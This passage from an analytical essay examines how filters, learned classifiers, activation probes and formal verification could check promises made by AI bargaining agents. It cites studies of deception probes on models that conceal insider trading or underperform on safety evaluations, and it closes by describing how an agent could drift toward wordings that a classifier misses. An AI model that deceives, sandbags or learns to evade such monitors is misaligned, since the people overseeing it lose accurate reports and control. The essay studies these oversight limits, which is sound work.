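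An oracle can also fail when the wording is clear. Liu and colleagues describe a market with about $7 million in trading on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the United States before April 2025. It settled as "yes" although no qualifying agreement existed. The fault was in the voting, so a better definition would not have helped.

Clearer drafting may not prevent disputes like the one about the suit, because such disputes may be hard to predict from the rules. In *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026) tested whether language models could predict disputes from a market's rules alone. They used 549 markets that led to a dispute and 549 that did not, so guessing would be right half the time. The best of the four models was right 57% of the time, and two did worse than guessing.

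Wen and colleagues conclude that disputes arise mainly from events and conflicting reports, not from the wording. That goes a little too far, since the models may have missed faults in the text. Liu and colleagues also found that more than half of the challenges they studied came from people who proposed an answer too early, which has little to do with meaning. Still, the result fits Hart's account, in which a word's doubtful cases often appear only when one occurs. "Live" probably seemed clear until Polymarket opened its American platform to a small group of testers. Bloomberg's *Polymarket Is Struggling With a $59 Million Bet About Itself* (2025) reports that traders who had bet more than $59 million on the launch date then disagreed about whether this limited opening counted as live.

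For the buyer, an oracle's timing matters as much as its accuracy. A vote that takes two to four days can settle whether the supplier owes compensation for a misleading message, but it is too slow to determine whether a filter should release the message while the buyer's agent waits.

### What Rice's theorem shows

Some writers make the much more general argument that rules fail on meaning because no computer program can judge it. They usually cite Rice's theorem, a 1953 result about properties of what programs do, such as "this program sometimes quotes above 100". If some programs have the property and others do not, no algorithm can decide correctly, for every program, whether it has the property.

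For any computation T, we can write a program that first runs T silently and then, if T finishes, quotes 112. This program quotes above 100 exactly when T finishes. A checker that judged all such programs correctly could therefore determine whether any computation finishes. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can do that.

In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) applied the theorem to filters that judge a language model's text by its meaning. They argued that such filtering is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm gets every case right. They acknowledged that their proof covers only text that describes programs, and that the theorem does not technically apply to real systems, where messages have a maximum length and computers have limited memory.

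The conference version, *Position* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024), repeats these caveats but claims in a highlighted takeaway next to them that no algorithm can universally determine whether text is permissible. *The hard problem of hard alignment*, a blog post by Noetic Engines, goes further and calls it a mathematical fact that nobody can prevent language models from outputting sentences that advocate violence. Its argument shows only that nobody can always predict whether a program will ever produce such a sentence, whereas a filter checks each sentence after it has been produced.

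"We can deliver 300 a week" is a finite message, and nobody has to run it to find out what it does. Amer and colleagues prove that if a model can produce every finite string, a perfect filter is impossible exactly when no algorithm can decide which strings the policy forbids. If messages have a maximum length, there are only finitely many, so a table with the right verdict for each would be a perfect filter. Nobody could write that table, because with 100 characters to choose from, there are 10¹⁰⁰⁰ messages of 500 characters. A correct checker for these messages therefore exists in principle, and the difficulty is finding a rule short enough to write down.

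Undecidability doesn't imply a high error rate either. Amer and colleagues show that for any fixed pattern of use, there is a filter that blocks everything forbidden and almost never blocks anything else, although there may be no general method for finding it. Their theorem about messages that lead a recipient to do harm assumes a recipient who carries out every encoded program exactly, with unlimited time and memory, and they state that it is "not a theorem about persuasion".

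Rice's theorem can't be applied to deception until someone specifies exactly which property counts as deception and which computations it applies to. The parties to a bargain usually get stuck before that point. If they can't agree whether an optimistic forecast counts as misleading, they haven't defined an exact set of forbidden messages, so no one can study whether that set is decidable.

A second theorem by Glukhov and colleagues does cover messages of limited length, but it assumes a recipient who wants the forbidden content and can decode a disguised version of it. The buyer is in the opposite position, because a message it cannot decode is unlikely to give it a false belief about capacity.

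Rice's theorem does matter when an agent writes or runs code. Suppose the supplier's agent writes an ordering script for the buyer to install, and promises that the script will never order more than 500 units in a week. No checker can verify this promise for every possible script, though an engineer may be able to prove it for a particular one. The parties can agree to accept only scripts that finish within a known number of steps. A checker could then run the script on a given week's data and count the units.

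*Governed Metaprogramming for Intelligent Systems* (McCann, 2026) describes a company's system that inspects a program's structure before allowing it to run. The inspection covers which tools and models the program can use and roughly what it will cost. It always finishes because it only reads a finite text. McCann accepts that a program can pass and still behave badly. He calls the inspection the strongest analysis that an algorithm can always complete, but he overlooks programs with a known limit on their steps.

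The inspection would show whether the ordering script can place orders, but not necessarily how many units it will order. A filter between the script and the ordering system can enforce the limit without predicting anything, by adding up the week's orders and blocking any order that would take the total above 500. Amer and colleagues prove that this kind of filter can be exact, as long as it receives every action and can stop each one before it takes effect.

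## Can a checker tell a threat or a bad intention from the actions alone?

The buyer's agent may also want to promise never to concede to threats, and the buyer might install a filter that blocks any payment made under a threat. If suppliers believe the promise, they have little reason to threaten, because carrying out a threat usually costs them money. But the filter has to recognise threats, and even a perfect understanding of the supplier's message is not enough for that.

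### "Pay 110 or I sell elsewhere"

As before, the part costs the supplier 70 to make and is worth 130 to the buyer. Suppose the supplier has signed a contract to sell it at 100 but runs no filter that enforces the contract. The buyer has already adapted its production line and has no other source for the part, and a lawsuit would cost more than it recovers. The supplier's agent now writes, "Pay 110 or I sell elsewhere."

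If another customer is offering 105, the supplier earns 35 per unit by leaving and only 30 by keeping the contract. It would leave even if it had no hope of getting 110, so it is reporting an outside option. If the other customer is offering 80, the supplier earns only 10 per unit by leaving, 20 less than by staying, so its message makes sense only as pressure.

The message and the rest of the trace are the same in both cases. The cases differ only in the other customer's price, which the filter does not receive, so by the indistinguishability argument, any filter with this trace must get one of them wrong. The supplier's reaction to a refusal may not show which case it is either, because a supplier with an offer of 80 might leave at a loss so that customers believe its next threat.

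Suppose the filter treats every such message as a threat and blocks the 110. A supplier with an offer of 105 leaves, and the buyer loses a deal worth 20 per unit. A supplier with an offer of 80 does best to back down and sell at 100, which earns the buyer 30 per unit. If a share p of these messages comes from suppliers with a better offer, refusing earns the buyer an average of 30(1 − p) per unit, while paying 110 always earns 20. Refusing is better only if p is below one third.

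Deterrence complicates this calculation. A believable promise discourages suppliers who are only applying pressure, as intended. The remaining messages then come mostly from suppliers with real alternatives, so p rises and the filter mainly blocks deals the buyer would want.

### Worse than what?

Philosophers usually separate threats from offers by asking whether a proposal makes someone worse or better off than a baseline course of events. *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* explains that theories focused on the coerced person need this baseline because offers can also put people under pressure. For example, someone who owns a rare book can ask a desperate collector for a high price without coercing the collector.

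Let n be what the recipient gets in the baseline, a what they get by complying and b what they get by refusing. A proposal is a threat if n > a > b, and an offer if a > b = n. When the supplier demands 110, the buyer gets 20 by complying (a) and 0 by refusing (b). If the supplier would otherwise have delivered at 100, n is 30 and the message is a threat. If the supplier would have left anyway, n is 0 and the message is an offer, because it gives the buyer a chance to keep the supplier.

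This calculation uses what would have happened without the message, but other baselines are possible. In his 1969 essay "Coercion", the philosopher Robert Nozick compared proposals with the normal and expected course of events. "Expected" can mean what people predict or what morality requires, which can conflict. In one of his cases, a drug supplier who usually sells an addict a dose for $20 one day also demands that the addict perform an unpleasant task. This is a threat compared with the usual sale, but an offer compared with a world in which the supplier behaves morally and sells no drugs. Nozick called it a threat, but *Power conferring legal rules as coercive offers?* points out that he gives priority to the predicted course in some cases and the moral one in others.

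Harry Frankfurt, another philosopher, rejected the normal course of events as too unstable a baseline. According to *Coercion* (2026), a lecture handout, he argued that a merchant who raises prices leaves customers worse off than before but is only making a poorer offer. His alternative, the "subtraction baseline", is roughly the situation without the proposer's contribution. Without the supplier, the buyer has no parts, so n is 0 whatever the other customer pays.

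| Baseline | Other customer offers 105 | Other customer offers 80 |
|---|---|---|
| What would have happened without the message | Offer | Threat |
| What the contract requires | Threat | Threat |
| The supplier's contribution removed | Offer | Offer |

Only the first baseline depends on the hidden price. If the contract is the baseline, a short rule is enough, because every demand above 100 backed by a refusal to deliver counts as a threat. The buyer's promise then becomes an action-level commitment to pay no more than the contract price, and the buyer accepts losing suppliers who have better offers elsewhere. Frankfurt's baseline would also be easy to program, but the filter would let both demands through.

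Work on AI agents generally defines threats by the threatener's interests. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) describes a threat as announcing a harmful action that the threatener would "otherwise not be interested in". By this definition, the supplier with an offer of 80 is making a threat and the one with an offer of 105 is not, but the filter would again need the other customer's price to distinguish them.

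### Surrogate goals

Refusing every threat does not protect the buyer from a supplier that carries one out. In 2017, Tobias Baumann proposed giving an agent a surrogate goal, an extra goal that draws threats away from what its owner cares about. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a rival threatens to spend $100 on negative advertising unless a business leaves the local market. The owner tells its agent to treat the rival burning $100 as being just as bad as the advertising. The rival can now threaten to burn the money instead, which costs the same and is just as likely to work. If the agent refuses and the rival burns the money, the business is unharmed.

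The buyer could do something similar. A supplier with an offer of 80 gives up 20 per unit by leaving, so it could instead threaten to burn 20 per unit and then deliver at 100 as agreed. The table shows each side's gain per unit, excluding what the buyer has already spent on its production line.

| What happens | Threat to leave | Threat to burn 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer pays 110 | Supplier 40, buyer 20 | Supplier 40, buyer 20 |
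| Buyer refuses, supplier backs down | Supplier 30, buyer 30 | Supplier 30, buyer 30 |
| Buyer refuses, supplier carries out the threat | Supplier 10, buyer 0 | Supplier 10, buyer 30 |

Neither side does worse in any row of the second column, and the buyer does better in the last one. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer call such a change a safe Pareto improvement. A Pareto improvement makes someone better off and nobody worse off, and a safe one does so without anyone having to predict how the original bargaining would have gone. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) applies the idea to players who act through computer programs. If p is the pair of programs they would have used and f changes them, then f must satisfy

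uᵢ(f(p)) ≥ uᵢ(p) for every player i and every p.

Most changes to a game do not meet this condition. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) gives the example of someone who can either let two people play Chicken, where each wants the other to swerve first, or give them $5 each. Which option is better for them depends on how they would have played Chicken. The supplier's two threats are easier to compare because each outcome in one column has a counterpart in the other. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) calls such a pairing an outcome correspondence and requires at least one possible outcome to become strictly better.

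The pairing works only if the buyer's agent concedes equally often to both threats. If it paid 40% of the time when the supplier threatened to leave but 5% of the time when the supplier threatened to burn money, the supplier would go back to threatening to leave. The supplier therefore needs evidence about how the agent would respond to each threat. A single trace in which the agent refuses a money-burning threat is consistent with either rate, so the promise to concede equally often is a hyperproperty, and checking it requires comparing runs.

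Oesterheld and colleagues made this comparison for language models. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally expensive threat to burn money, and sampled 20 responses to each threat. The simplest of their four methods explains the surrogate goal in the prompt, and the second fine-tunes the model on suitable responses. The third uses separate calls to the model to detect whether the message contains a surrogate threat, translate it into the corresponding ordinary threat, and respond to the translation without any mention of surrogate goals. The fourth fine-tunes the model for the translation step.

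Fine-tuning matched the original responses most closely. The three-step method was nearly as close, and simple prompting was much less so. The team also tested 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn for reasons unrelated to threats, such as a bush fire, where the surrogate goal should change nothing. In these scenarios, the three-step method shifted behaviour by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points, and fine-tuning shifted it by about 9. These results come from older models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-3.5 often refused to translate threats, so it gave valid results for only 55 scenarios.

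The three-step method also lets the supplier inspect the short program that connects the calls. If detection and translation worked perfectly, the response would have to match, but both steps depend on a language model. If the supplier tests the agent from outside instead, and the concession rate is near 50%, it needs about 200 runs with each threat before a difference of 10 percentage points is twice its standard error.

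Threats to burn money have one advantage for a checker, because a supplier rarely has a good commercial reason to burn its own money, though it may have one to sell elsewhere. If suppliers did switch to such threats, the filter would seldom need the other customer's price.

### What a definition of intention needs

The supplier's promise not to delay deliveries in order to get a higher price raises the same difficulty, because whether a delay breaks the promise depends on the supplier's reason for it. Researchers have defined intention precisely enough to calculate it, and their definitions show what a filter would need to detect it.

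Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, start from the idea that people intend an outcome if they would not have acted without being able to affect it. To test whether an agent chose action a for the sake of outcomes O, fix O at the values that a would produce and ask whether some alternative is now at least as good:

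EU(a) ≤ max EU(a′, with O as under a), for a′ in a reference set of alternatives.

EU is the agent's expected utility. The set O must also be minimal, meaning that no smaller subset satisfies the condition. This excludes side effects that did not influence the choice.

For example, three suppliers might each move a delivery from 3 March to 10 March and then sell express handling for 25 per unit. On-time delivery normally earns 30 per unit, and waiting costs 2 in storage. The first supplier has a working machine and makes a profit of 20 on express handling. The second has a broken machine, so delivering on time would cost it an extra 60 per unit, and express handling costs it the full 25 it charges. The third also has a broken machine but makes a profit of 20 on express handling.

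| Supplier's gain per unit | Working machine | Broken machine, no express profit | Broken machine, express profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay and sell express handling | 48 | 28 | 48 |
| Deliver on time | 30 | −30 | −30 |
| Deliver on time, express profit guaranteed | 50 | −30 | −10 |
| Deliver on time, extra cost removed | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Deliver on time, both changes | 50 | 30 | 50 |

The first supplier would have delivered on time if the express profit were guaranteed (50 against 48 for delaying), so it delayed to earn that profit. The second would have delivered on time if the extra cost were removed, so it delayed to avoid that cost. The third would have delivered on time only with both changes, so under the definition it intended both outcomes. But it would also have delayed with no express profit, because waiting would still have earned 28 instead of −30. The buyer and supplier would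 have to decide whether their promise covers this case.

Each verdict requires a causal model of what follows from each action, the agent's beliefs about which model is true, its utilities and a set of alternatives. The trace contains only the two delivery dates and the fee, so the main obstacle is missing information. Given those inputs, a program could easily compute the verdict here, and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner show that the calculation stays manageable whenever only a few outcomes matter to the agent.

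People can dispute which alternatives to compare an action with, much as they can dispute the baseline. In one of their examples, someone takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. If the alternative is not working, he intended both to earn the money and to impress her. If the alternative is a job that pays the same but would please his parents instead, he intended only to impress her. A supplier could similarly argue about whether to compare its delay with on-time delivery or with cancelling the order.

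In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) refine this approach. Their first definition of intention also needs the agent's own causal model and utilities, but their second relies on behaviour. If an observer guarantees an outcome in advance and the agent then acts differently, that outcome was one of its reasons for acting. They prove that the two definitions agree for an agent that always chooses the best action, whatever the observer changes, and departs from its default only when another action is strictly better.

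One trial of the behavioural test used GPT-4. When a user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, the model told them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended aspirin. Under the definition, this change meant that GPT-4 had intended its first answer to get the user to seek help.

The test gave a doubtful verdict in another case. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive into English, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied literally, the test implies that the model had intended to teach the user to make the explosive. Ward and colleagues suggest that the added sentence may have made the model recognise what the text was about, or may have changed how it weighed helpfulness against harm. In either case, the sentence changed more than the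 one outcome the test was meant to vary.

With the supplier's permission, the buyer could run this test on a copy of the agent by guaranteeing the express profit and checking whether the delivery is still late. This would expose the first supplier. The third would still delay, so the buyer would also have to try guaranteeing combinations of outcomes. Ten possible reasons give 1,023 combinations, and Ward and colleagues accept that checking them all is infeasible in practice.

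### How labour boards judge good faith

People judge intentions in bargaining without formal causal models. The US National Labor Relations Act requires an employer to bargain in good faith with its workers' union and forbids negotiating only for show while avoiding an agreement. In a 1980 decision, California's farm labour board, the ALRB, examined all of an employer's conduct, at the bargaining table and away from it, to decide whether the employer had negotiated with "a bona fide intent to reach an agreement".

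The same behaviour can be honest hard bargaining in one negotiation and pretence in another. In 1964, the First Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that isolated acts or statements do not outweigh a finding of good faith when the conduct as a whole supports it. Proskauer's *NLRB upholds employer's bargaining and demotions post impasse as lawful* describes a case in which an administrative judge found bad faith partly because the employer had made a threat before a union election. The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which enforces the National Labor Relations Act, overruled the judge for considering only part of the bargaining.

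The NLRB's *Bargaining in good faith with employees' union representative* also lists simpler legal duties, such as not going around the union to deal directly with the workers it represents. In *NLRB v. Katz* (1962), the Supreme Court treated an employer's changes to matters under negotiation, made without first consulting the union, as a violation even though the Board had made no finding of overall bad faith. A filter could enforce such a rule fairly easily if the trace recorded the topics under negotiation, the consultations and the changes.

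A checker can only partly identify a refusal to discuss a topic from the actions alone. Judge Garcia (2024) describes a case in which the Board found that a hotel company had refused throughout months of negotiations to discuss wages, health benefits and retirement benefits. A program could count the refusals, but someone still has to distinguish a refusal to discuss wages from a firm position on them. One of the three appeals judges in that case dissented.

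A labour board, like a court, can wait for the evidence, but the supplier's filter has to decide on 3 March whether to allow a new delivery date, before the offer of express handling that might later look suspicious.

### Reading the network instead

The supplier's policy is a neural network, so a checker could examine what happens inside it. The agent's written reasoning is easier to read, but *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) cites evidence that such reasoning does not always match what the model is doing. The paper studies activations, the numbers a network computes internally while it processes text. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds the results to give a score. If deceptive and honest answers produce different activations, the score can separate them.

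In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research trained such probes on Llama-3.3-70B and tested them on cases such as a model concealing insider trading or deliberately underperforming on a safety evaluation. Bajwa and Poesio reused the training method on a smaller model with 8 billion parameters. They gave this model 306 true statements with the endings removed, each once after an instruction describing an honest assistant and once after one describing a deceptive assistant. The probe received only the activations from the statement, whose wording was the same in both versions.

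The standard measure for these probes, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. In one test, the honest and deceptive answers had exactly the same text, and only the background scenario made one deceptive. The best probe reached 0.992, although the test had only 54 examples. In a larger set of role-playing scenarios, where the honest and deceptive answers differed, the best probe reached 0.706. Bajwa and Poesio report that the Apollo probe reached 0.964 on this set with the larger model, and suggest that model size explains the gap.

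The result on identical answers matters for the buyer because a filter that receives only the answer can do no better than chance there. Activations can therefore supply some of the missing information. But the two versions had different instructions, and a checker that could read those instructions might have told the versions apart without a probe. The probe may be detecting that the scenario includes a reason to lie, which is useful evidence but not the same as detecting an intention.

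Bajwa and Poesio also added the probes' directions to the model's activations to test whether this would make it more deceptive. Doing so often changed the model's answer when they asked whether a dialogue was deceptive, but had little effect on how deceptive its own replies were, as judged by another language model. So a probe can separate examples well even if its direction isn't what makes the model deceive.

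Probes can also depend on features of the training text that have nothing to do with deception. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) found AUROC values of at least 0.998 on clean data across four model sizes, but performance collapsed when the writing style changed. Adding varied styles to the training data restored the average to between 0.979 and 0.983, even for styles absent from that data. Transfer between subject areas was harder, so a probe trained on everyday lies might work poorly on messages about production capacity until someone collects suitable examples.

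Even a perfect deception probe would not detect every threat. A supplier who says "Pay 110 or I sell elsewhere" might have another offer of 80 and sincerely plan to leave if the buyer refuses, so the threat contains no lie. A supplier can also delay a delivery for money without making a false statement. To check a promise not to do this, someone would have to train a probe on activations from deliberate and accidental delays, and whoever labelled those examples would first need to know why each delivery was late.

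A probe also requires access to the supplier's network while the network is running, which the supplier may be reluctant to give. The probe is small, with about four thousand weights for the 8-billion-parameter model, and the program that applies it takes only a few lines. But both the probe and the network it reads are learned, so the buyer's engineer could read every weight and still not know which messages the probe would flag.

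## What is lost when a learned classifier does the checking?

A supplier could add learned components other than a deception probe to its wrapper, such as a classifier for misleading messages. But the buyer cannot tell what the classifier will block by inspecting its weights, any more than it can tell what the agent will do by inspecting the policy's weights.

### The regress argument

This worry leads to an argument that a learned checker achieves nothing:

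1. The policy is opaque, so the buyer cannot rely on the agent's promises.
2. The supplier adds a readable filter, and the buyer can work out what it will block.
3. The filter cannot recognise a misleading message.
4. The supplier adds a classifier that can.
5. The buyer now has to trust a second opaque network, so it is back where it started. A third network to check the second would only repeat the problem.

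The premise about the policy is correct, but the premise about the filter is slightly overstated. A readable rule can still misstate the written policy it came from, as the hand-written baggage check did. *PolicyGuard* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) makes this point in defence of learned checkers.

Short rules miss most misleading messages. A classifier can make up for a missing rule, but only if it has the information needed to make the judgment. The PolicyGuard system puts a judge model between a customer-service agent and its tools. When the agent proposes a call that would change a record, the judge receives the conversation and the written policy, then either passes the call or blocks it and tells the agent what is missing. In one test, Kang and colleagues withheld the conversation from the judge. The agent then failed all 104 attempts at tasks that required a change, compared with a 26%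 success rate when the judge had the conversation.

A classifier can still help the buyer, even though the buyer has to trust a second opaque network. Without it, every misleading message the agent writes would reach the buyer, and now only those the classifier misses do. How much this helps depends on how often the classifier misses this particular agent's misleading messages, and on whether the buyer can find that out.

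If the buyer uses a learned classifier instead of a readable rule, it has to trust more components. It also has no formal definition of "misleading" against which anyone could prove the classifier correct, and it doesn't know how the classifier will err on new messages.

### More components to trust

A classifier depends on everything the price cap does, plus its weights, the threshold above which it blocks, the examples it learned from, and the people or models that labelled those examples. A judge model also depends on its prompt. If an outside company hosts the model, the parties have to trust that company not to replace it without telling them.

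The PolicyGuard experiments give some idea of how much these parts matter. An agent running on GPT-5.4 attempted 50 airline tasks four times each, and a task counted as a success only if all four attempts succeeded. The correct action was to refuse the customer's request in 24 tasks and to change a record in the other 26. Some versions of the judge also had a checklist that a language model generated from the written policy.

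| Check on the agent | All 50 tasks | 24 refusals | 26 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23 | 18 | 5 |
| Agent reviews its own call, with checklist | 25 | 20 | 5 |
| Judge on GPT-5.4, no checklist | 24 | 22 | 2 |
| Judge on GPT-5.4, with checklist | 29 | 24 | 5 |
| Judge on GPT-5.4-mini, with checklist | 26 | 22 | 4 |

The judge lost 3 of the 29 tasks when it was moved to a smaller model and 5 when the checklist was removed. With so few tasks, chance could explain part of these differences, and Kang and colleagues do not claim to have shown statistically that the checklist helps. A buyer should still test the checker again, as if it were new, after changing the model or rewording the prompt.

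PolicyGuard's judge checks only calls that change a record, so the agent can promise a refund in conversation without any check. This gap would be more serious in bargaining than in customer service, because a supplier's agent makes most of its commitments in messages, and the judge would have to check every message.

### What a proof about a neural network covers

An engineer might hope to make up for the classifier's opacity by proving that it works. Researchers can prove some things about neural networks, and the statements have a standard form. Let N be the network, R a region of possible inputs and S a set of acceptable outputs. A verification tool tries to show that

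N(x) ∈ S for every x in R,

or else to find a counterexample, which is an x in R for which the statement is false. Unlike a test, a successful proof covers every input in R, including those that nobody thought to try.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) verified networks that advise unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions. It proved, for example, that a network always reports "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is far enough away. Here the region R is a range of distances, speeds and headings. Each network has 300 units that compute max(0, z), which leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. A naive method has to consider both cases for every unit, which gives up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. The paper's algorithm can ignore many of the units, so it is often much faster.

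No known method is fast for every network, and Katz and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete. Their proof turns a notoriously hard type of logic puzzle into a network. Each clause of the puzzle, such as "a or b or not c", becomes a few units that compute

1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃)),

where each q is 1 if its part of the clause is true and 0 if it is false. The result is 1 if at least one part is true and 0 otherwise. The network adds up the results for all n clauses, and the total is n only for an input that solves the whole puzzle. A tool that could quickly verify any network could therefore quickly solve any such puzzle, and most computer scientists believe that this is impossible.

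Tools have improved much since then. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the best tool settled 3,164 of the 3,373 main-track problems within the time limits, proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The networks ranged from a few hundred parameters to 138 million, but many of the properties covered tiny regions, such as all images in which no pixel differs from the original by more than 1/255 of its range. Several tools also gave wrong or unsupported answers, and one early prototype did so 955 times. A buyer who relies on a proof therefore has to add the verification tool to the trusted base.

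Language models are harder to verify. According to *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), the main formal methods so far apply only to small networks. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) describes exact solvers as intractable for deep language models, so it proves properties only of the final stage of a guardrail classifier. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports what may be the first verification of a 124-million-parameter model, GPT-2, from input to output, but only for very small changes to the numbers that represent the text. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) proves more about how a model of this size works, but only for a modified GPT-2 and a fixed set of 1,280 prompts.

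Better verification tools may overcome the problem of size, but they would still need a property to prove. The buyer wants to know that the classifier blocks a message exactly when the message is misleading. To prove that, a tool needs a definition of "misleading" written as a formula over the network's inputs, and nobody has one. If the parties had such a formula, they could usually put it straight into the filter instead of using a classifier, unless it took too long to compute.

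One set of problems in the competition, safeNLP, comes closer to checking meaning. It tests small networks that sort sentences, for example by whether a user is asking if the chatbot is human. A separate language model first converts each sentence into a list of 30 numbers called an embedding. The designers generate many rewordings of a sentence and find the smallest box that contains all their embeddings. The tool then tries to prove that the network gives every point in the box the same label. The network has only about 4,000 parameters, and the proof does not cover the much larger model that produces the embeddings.

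Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, explain why such a proof can still mislead. Most points in a box correspond to no sentence, so a proof may cover infinitely many points but hardly any real messages. A box can also contain a sentence with a different meaning. They asked a language model to rephrase "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?", and one of its suggestions was "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which drops the question of whether the chatbot is human. If the embedding of that sentence lies in the box, the proof guarantees that the network will label it wrongly. Casadio and colleagues call this mismatch between regions of numbers and sentence meanings the "embedding gap".

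The supplier's messages could easily cause the same problem. A box around rewordings of "We can deliver 300 a week" might also contain "We can deliver 200 a week", which differs by one digit and is true. It might leave out "Other customers have had 300 a week from us", which is the kind of message that worries the buyer.

Some narrower properties would still be worth proving. If the classifier receives the agent's stated volume and the true capacity as two separate numbers, a tool could check that raising the stated volume further above capacity never makes the classifier more lenient. The competition includes similar problems, in which a larger input must always produce a larger output. Such a proof would rule out one strange type of error, but it would not cover the message about other customers, which doesn't state the supplier's current capacity.

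### Errors on unfamiliar messages

Without a proof, the buyer has to rely on tests. *Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance* (Pitis, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) offers useful evidence about how learned checkers handle new rules and real conversations. Its verifier receives a conversation, the agent's latest reply and a list of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the reply cites the regulation it applies. It processes the conversation once and then answers each question separately, so adding a question does not change the other answers. A version with 4 billion parameters answers 1,000 questions about a conversation of about 4,000 tokens (word fragments) in 1.81 seconds on a single graphics processor, which would be fast enough to check messages before they go out.

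The supplier and buyer would first have to break "do not mislead" into questions that someone could answer from the trace. The verifier does not check anything the questions leave out. It answers "not applicable" both when a rule doesn't apply and when the conversation doesn't contain the answer. A buyer would want to tell these cases apart, because only the second means the filter lacks information.

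Pitis and colleagues trained the verifier on questions drawn from three sets of regulations. It answered 88.8% of questions correctly in new conversations about the same regulations, but only 77.7% in conversations that brought in rules on health privacy and card payments. The accuracy of GPT-5.4, which had no such training, also fell, from 83.9% to 75.5%, so much of the verifier's drop seems to come from harder questions rather than unfamiliar rules. Whatever the cause, the buyer would face the lower accuracy, and the results on familiar rules would not have predicted it.

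Those conversations were synthetic. On 50 real calls about insurance benefits, the best 4-billion-parameter model answered 87% of 417 questions correctly, but the three versions of this size accepted 19% to 26% of the real violations, usually with high confidence. Sending only the uncertain cases to a person would therefore catch few of the violations they missed. Pitis and colleagues conclude that such verifiers are better suited to monitoring and escalation than to enforcing rules on their own. They haven't tested the verifier against agents trained to get past it.

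The buyer could run its own tests, but it would need many misleading messages to show that a classifier rarely misses one. A classifier with a true miss rate of 1% would still catch 300 in a row about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so the buyer needs roughly 300 misleading messages without a single miss before it can be fairly confident that the rate is below 1%. If only 20 messages in 10,000 are misleading, collecting 300 would take about 150,000 real messages. Messages written for testing are easier to get, but they may not resemble what the agent will write.

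The classifier's labels are also hard to verify. Someone can check a camera's count of warehouse boxes against the shelves, but the only standard for whether a message is misleading is how people interpret it. In an audit by Pitis and colleagues, three people judged whether agents had met 75 requirements, and any two of them agreed on 87 to 92% of the items. More background resolved most of these disagreements. But as long as people disagree about one message in ten, they can't measure whether a classifier's error rate is as low as 1%.

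### How many blocked messages are real violations?

Suppose that the parties do measure the error rates and the results are excellent. The classifier misses 1% of misleading messages and wrongly blocks 0.5% of honest ones. The agent writes 10,000 messages, of which 20 are misleading. The classifier blocks 19.8 of those on average, and it also blocks about 50 of the 9,980 honest messages. The share of blocked messages that are really misleading is

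(20 × 0.99) / (20 × 0.99 + 9,980 × 0.005) ≈ 19.8 / 69.7 ≈ 28%.

The table shows how this share changes with the error rates. The 20% miss rate is close to the best result on the insurance calls.

| Misleading messages missed | Honest messages blocked | Correct blocks | Wrong blocks | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 19.8 | 50 | 28% |
| 20% | 0.5% | 16 | 50 | 24% |
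| 1% | 5% | 19.8 | 499 | 4% |
| 1% | 0.05% | 19.8 | 5 | 80% |

Because violations are rare, the share of blocks that are mistakes depends mostly on the false alarms. The buyer should not treat a blocked message as evidence of bad faith when about 7 in 10 blocks are mistakes. Those mistakes harm the supplier, since 50 honest messages arrive late or not at all, so it will push for a higher threshold, which also lets more misleading messages through.

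Overall accuracy would be a poor guide in this negotiation. With the rates in the first row, the classifier is correct on about 99.5% of messages, while one that lets everything through is correct on about 99.8%.

A person could review the 70 blocked messages, which is far less work than reviewing 10,000. The reviewer would restore most of the honest ones, but the review would cause a delay and add another person to the trusted base. It also would not catch the misleading messages that the classifier lets through, because the reviewer never receives them.

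### When the agent can choose its wording

These calculations assume that the classifier's verdicts do not influence what the agent writes. Suppose instead that the agent has 100 misleading ways to say the same thing, and it sends one that the classifier allows. If each has a 1% chance of getting through and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

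The classifier has not changed, and its measured miss rate is still 1%. But an agent that learns from closed deals can drift towards wordings the classifier misses without anyone intending it, just as it can drift towards wordings that a list of banned phrases doesn't cover.

The assumption of independence is unrealistic, and the true figure could be much lower or much higher. Different wordings of one claim resemble each other, so a classifier that catches one will probably catch many of the others. In the extreme case, it catches either all 100 or none, and the chance of a miss stays at 1%.

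However, if the classifier consistently misses one style of message, an agent that learns may come to use that style for every misleading claim, and then nearly all of them get through. The 1% figure would still be correct for the messages in the original test, but the agent would no longer be writing messages like those.

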